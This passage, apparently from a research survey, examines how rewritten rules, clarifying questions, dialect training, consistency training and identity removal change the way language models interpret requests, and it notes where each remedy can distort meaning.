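|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| 4 | "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| 5 | "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
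| 42 | "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| 53 | "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, the entropy would be 0.413. At an entropy of 0.033, one interpreter would dissent in only about 8% of conversations.

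### Whether the rewritten rules still mean the same thing

Some of this agreement came from changing what the rules require. The original Rule 2 requires a model to oppose slavery, while the revision only forbids it to promote or condone slavery. The paper's discussion describes this change backwards, as if the revision had added a duty to condemn slavery, but the phrase "discourage and oppose" appears in its list of original rules. A neutral summary of the Atlantic slave trade for a school project could fail the original rule because it doesn't argue against slavery, but it would pass the revised one. A reply about spreadsheet formulas would also pass the revised rule, but it was unclear whether it passed the original.

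Rules 4 and 5 also changed from a duty to respect something into a ban on violating it. Rules 42 and 53 may have become more demanding. The spreadsheet reply poses no threat to humanity, but it doesn't prioritise actions that reduce global risks either. We can't tell from low entropy whether the interpreters agreed that such a reply complied or that it didn't.

He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. Each person gave a score of 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. A majority accepted each revision in the table. Rule 2 had the lowest average, 0.43, so one or two of the seven saw a significant change. Rules 42 and 53 both scored 1.00.

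The simpler version of the method, without training, did much worse, and a majority accepted its revision for only one of the five rules. This version changed Rule 53 to require every reply to include an original "song or rhyme" promoting positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the new rule has almost nothing to do with long-term risks.

Rewarding similarity to the original text didn't always preserve its meaning, because the reward compared characters. A model trained on Rule 53 alone produced the rule "Your response must prioritize long-term consequences for humanity". It looks close to the original but no longer mentions risk, and its average score was −0.71.

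The human check compared wordings, so it could miss changes that appear only when someone applies the rule. A stronger test would use cases where the drafters had already decided the right verdict, such as the school project, and count how many verdicts each revision reversed. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent. All 12 interpreters were also the same model, so the low entropies don't show that different models would agree about the new rules.

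### Letting an agent ask

When a request lacks something that only the user knows, a better prompt or rule can't supply it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured how much agents gain from being able to ask for missing details. They started with long tasks that agents could usually make good progress on, such as using online services, doing office work in a simulated company and repairing software. They then had a model delete one or two important details, such as what "top" means in "list top customers".

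Pu and colleagues ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see which deletions mattered, and kept 285 tasks. The agents in these trials had failed every attempt at 121 of them, so the results can't measure how often missing details cause failure in ordinary work. A language model played the user, answering questions about the deleted details and telling the agent to use its own judgement about anything else.

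The table shows results for 100 tasks involving online services. A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instruction | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
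| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking for clarification recovered more than half of the lost successes for most of the models, but none regained its full score. Results varied more in software repair, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, about the same as with full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the simulated company, being able to ask added only 4 to 7 points.

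A short note about the user changed how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. When the note said the user was waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. Compared with no note, the first note led to 80 more questions but added only about 2 points, which might not justify the interruptions.

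### When questions fail

A judging model looked for faults in the agents' questions and in how the agents used the replies. The most common fault was poor wording, usually because the agent combined several questions into one. The judge found poor wording in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked a question. But GPT-5.2 also had one of the largest gains from asking, so combining questions is probably not a serious fault.

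Other faults matter more. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of these attempts and misunderstood the reply in 30%. For Gemini 3 Flash, both figures were 8%, but it failed to ask about something important in 31%, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. In a shorter account of the study, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) describe a general pattern in which models that seldom ask needless questions tend to ask too few.

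An agent can also misunderstand the user's reply to a clarifying question. If it asks which customers count as "top" and the user answers "the big ones", it still has to decide whether "big" refers to revenue or number of orders.

The 285 tasks also leave out harder cases, because their missing details were deleted outright, which can leave an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption instead. They didn't test words with more than one sense, but an agent that takes "bonnet" to mean a hat may not realise there is anything to ask.

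### Training a model to ask

Ellinger and Groh's training made a model ask about unclear pronouns, but their main comparison didn't show whether it would also ask unnecessary questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) measured both unnecessary questions and failures to ask when a user's reference was ambiguous. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues where none was needed, but in only 26.1% of those where one was. One trained version asked in every ambiguous dialogue and in none of the others. It also stopped after the ideal number of questions 98% of the time.

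Dialogues that needed more than one question were harder. Fine-tuning on example conversations produced the right number of questions in 89.1% of the dialogues that needed two, but only 66.7% of those that needed three. In one reinforcement learning run, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three.

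These results are strong, but the researchers knew exactly which references were ambiguous and how many questions would resolve them. Ordinary users don't provide that information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a training method that separately rewards the decision to ask and the quality of the question, using a simulated user who knows the intended meaning. In its example, a user asks about a company's operating losses, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. Several such training methods exist, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that models still seldom ask clarifying questions in practice.

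### Training on dialects

Developers can also train a model on more dialect text. Several earlier methods, such as TADA and HyperLoRA, add small trained components that help a model handle dialect in the user's message. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a model could write in dialect. They continued training three small open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then trained them to follow instructions.

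The table shows scores on GLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, and on VALUE, which rewrites those tests in African American English. The later scores are from the version that was instruction-trained in ordinary English.

| Model | Standard English, before | Standard English, after | African American English, before | African American English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
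| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap in scores between the two kinds of English narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at African American English. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its score in standard English fell. Gemma's gap narrowed because its scores fell in both, but more in standard English. All three models would appear to have improved if only the gap were reported.

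Even Qwen's improvement may not have come from the dialect text. Its score on African American English fell to 50.3 after training on that text and rose only after the instruction training. None of the study's tests isolated the meaning of a dialect word, so we can't tell whether any of the models became more likely to interpret "bonnet" correctly.

To teach the models to write in dialect, Painter and colleagues used software to convert the example replies into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two people familiar with each dialect then compared Llama's replies before and after this training. When they didn't call a tie, they judged the reply from after training more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

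The researchers also tried rewarding the model for using grammatical features from a linguistic atlas. One method produced the most of these features, according to their detector, but neither people nor a judging model chose its output most often as the most dialectal. One model trained this way wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Using many such features together may produce a caricature of the dialect instead of something a speaker would write.

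Dilsiz and colleagues found that small models chose the right Indian English expression from four options only 54% of the time. Painter and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about small models when they argue that current models already understand dialect and mainly fail to produce it. Understanding and production also need separate tests, because a model could use dialect grammar throughout its reply and still misunderstand a dialect word in the question.

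### Training for the same answer

Consistency training more directly targets the arbitrary variation that paraphrase controls reveal. Developers give a model two versions of a request, such as a standard English question and a paraphrase or dialect version of it, and penalise differences between its answers. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would avoid the penalty completely, so the training also has to reward correct answers.

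The choice of pairs matters just as much. "She be studying" and "She is always studying" are a reasonable pair because they mean roughly the same thing. The same biscuit request from Leeds and from Alabama would be a bad pair, because training the model to treat the two alike would stop it from correctly adapting to what "biscuit" means in each place.

As Zhou and colleagues' image model learned dialect words, it got worse at the same words' standard American senses unless the training also included examples of those senses. Consistency training on dialect text would probably need similar examples, where the same word should lead to different answers.

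### Removing irrelevant facts about the user

To stop a user's identity from changing answers when it shouldn't, a system can remove mentions of it before the model sees the question. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system. Software finds phrases that describe the user, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model decides whether removing each phrase would change the information needed for the answer. Another model deletes or neutralises the irrelevant phrases, and the system answers the edited question. It can then adapt the tone to the user, as long as a final check finds no change in content.

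Researchers tested three open models with 18 stated identities, covering education, religion, race, work, age and gender. They measured how far each identity's score was from the average, then took the mean of those differences. Scores of 79%, 80% and 81%, for example, would give a mean difference of 0.67 points. For Llama 3.3 70B on questions about common misconceptions, removing the stated identity reduced the mean difference from 0.89 to 0.15 points.

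Removing identity reduced the differences by 57% to 89% across four tests, over the three models. Telling the models to ignore identity was less reliable and made their refusals of harmful requests more uneven. But the differences were mostly small to begin with. The largest was 4.48 points, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on general-knowledge questions. Removing identity reduced it to 0.25, and the instruction to ignore identity reduced it almost as much, to 0.61.

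The edits did little damage in these tests. Llama's accuracy on the misconception questions was 80.5%, compared with 80.3% when the prompt had never mentioned an identity. People agreed with 98.8% of a sample of 500 edits. In one mistake, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

The answers to those questions rarely depended on the user. But some answers do, as when someone asks, "I'm British. How do I get a dent out of my bonnet?" Here "dent" also suggests that the bonnet is part of a car. In "I'm British. Where can I buy a new bonnet?" the nationality may be the only evidence of that meaning. In the earlier invented calculation, a model that always chose the more likely sense would be wrong for 20% of Britons if it was given their nationality, and for 80% if the system had removed it.

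The relevance check should prevent this, but only if the checking model has learned the British sense of "bonnet" and applies it during the check. If it applies only the hat sense, it will classify the nationality as irrelevant. The safeguard can therefore fail in the same cases as the model it protects. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did not include nationality in the six categories they tested, so their 98.8% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen.

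The method also handles only what users say about themselves, not what their writing style suggests. Removing dialect would mean rewriting the message in standard English, and a system that misread "whip" would pass on a clear sentence with the wrong meaning.

### Matching the remedy to the variation

Each remedy addresses a different problem and can make some readings worse.

| Remedy | Variation it can reduce | How it can reduce fidelity |
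|---|---|---|
| Choosing which requirements to state | A model meets a requirement only sometimes | The search drops an important requirement to raise the average |
| Giving judges an interpretive strategy | Judges apply one rule in different ways | The strategy imposes a reading that the drafters didn't intend |
| Rewriting a rule | The wording allows several verdicts | The new rule is easier to apply but requires something else |
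| Asking the user | The model guesses at missing information | The model misunderstands the reply |
| Training on dialects | Scores are lower in dialect | The model gets worse at standard English |
| Consistency training | Equivalent requests get different answers | The model ignores a difference that the writer intended |
| Removing identity cues | Irrelevant facts about the user change the answer | The system deletes a clue to the right sense |

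An invented example shows how a consistency score can hide harm. In it, 80 Americans and 20 Britons ask for a biscuit recipe and mention their nationality. The model gives each person the kind of recipe they meant 90% of the time, so about eight Americans and two Britons get the wrong one. If everyone asks twice, the two answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

The developer then removes nationality from the messages, and the model gives everyone the American recipe. The answers now agree 100% of the time, but the number of wrong recipes has doubled to 20, and all of them go to British users. Repeating the edited prompt would not reveal the problem. The developer would find it by sending the same request once from a British user and once from an American, and checking whether the recipes differ.
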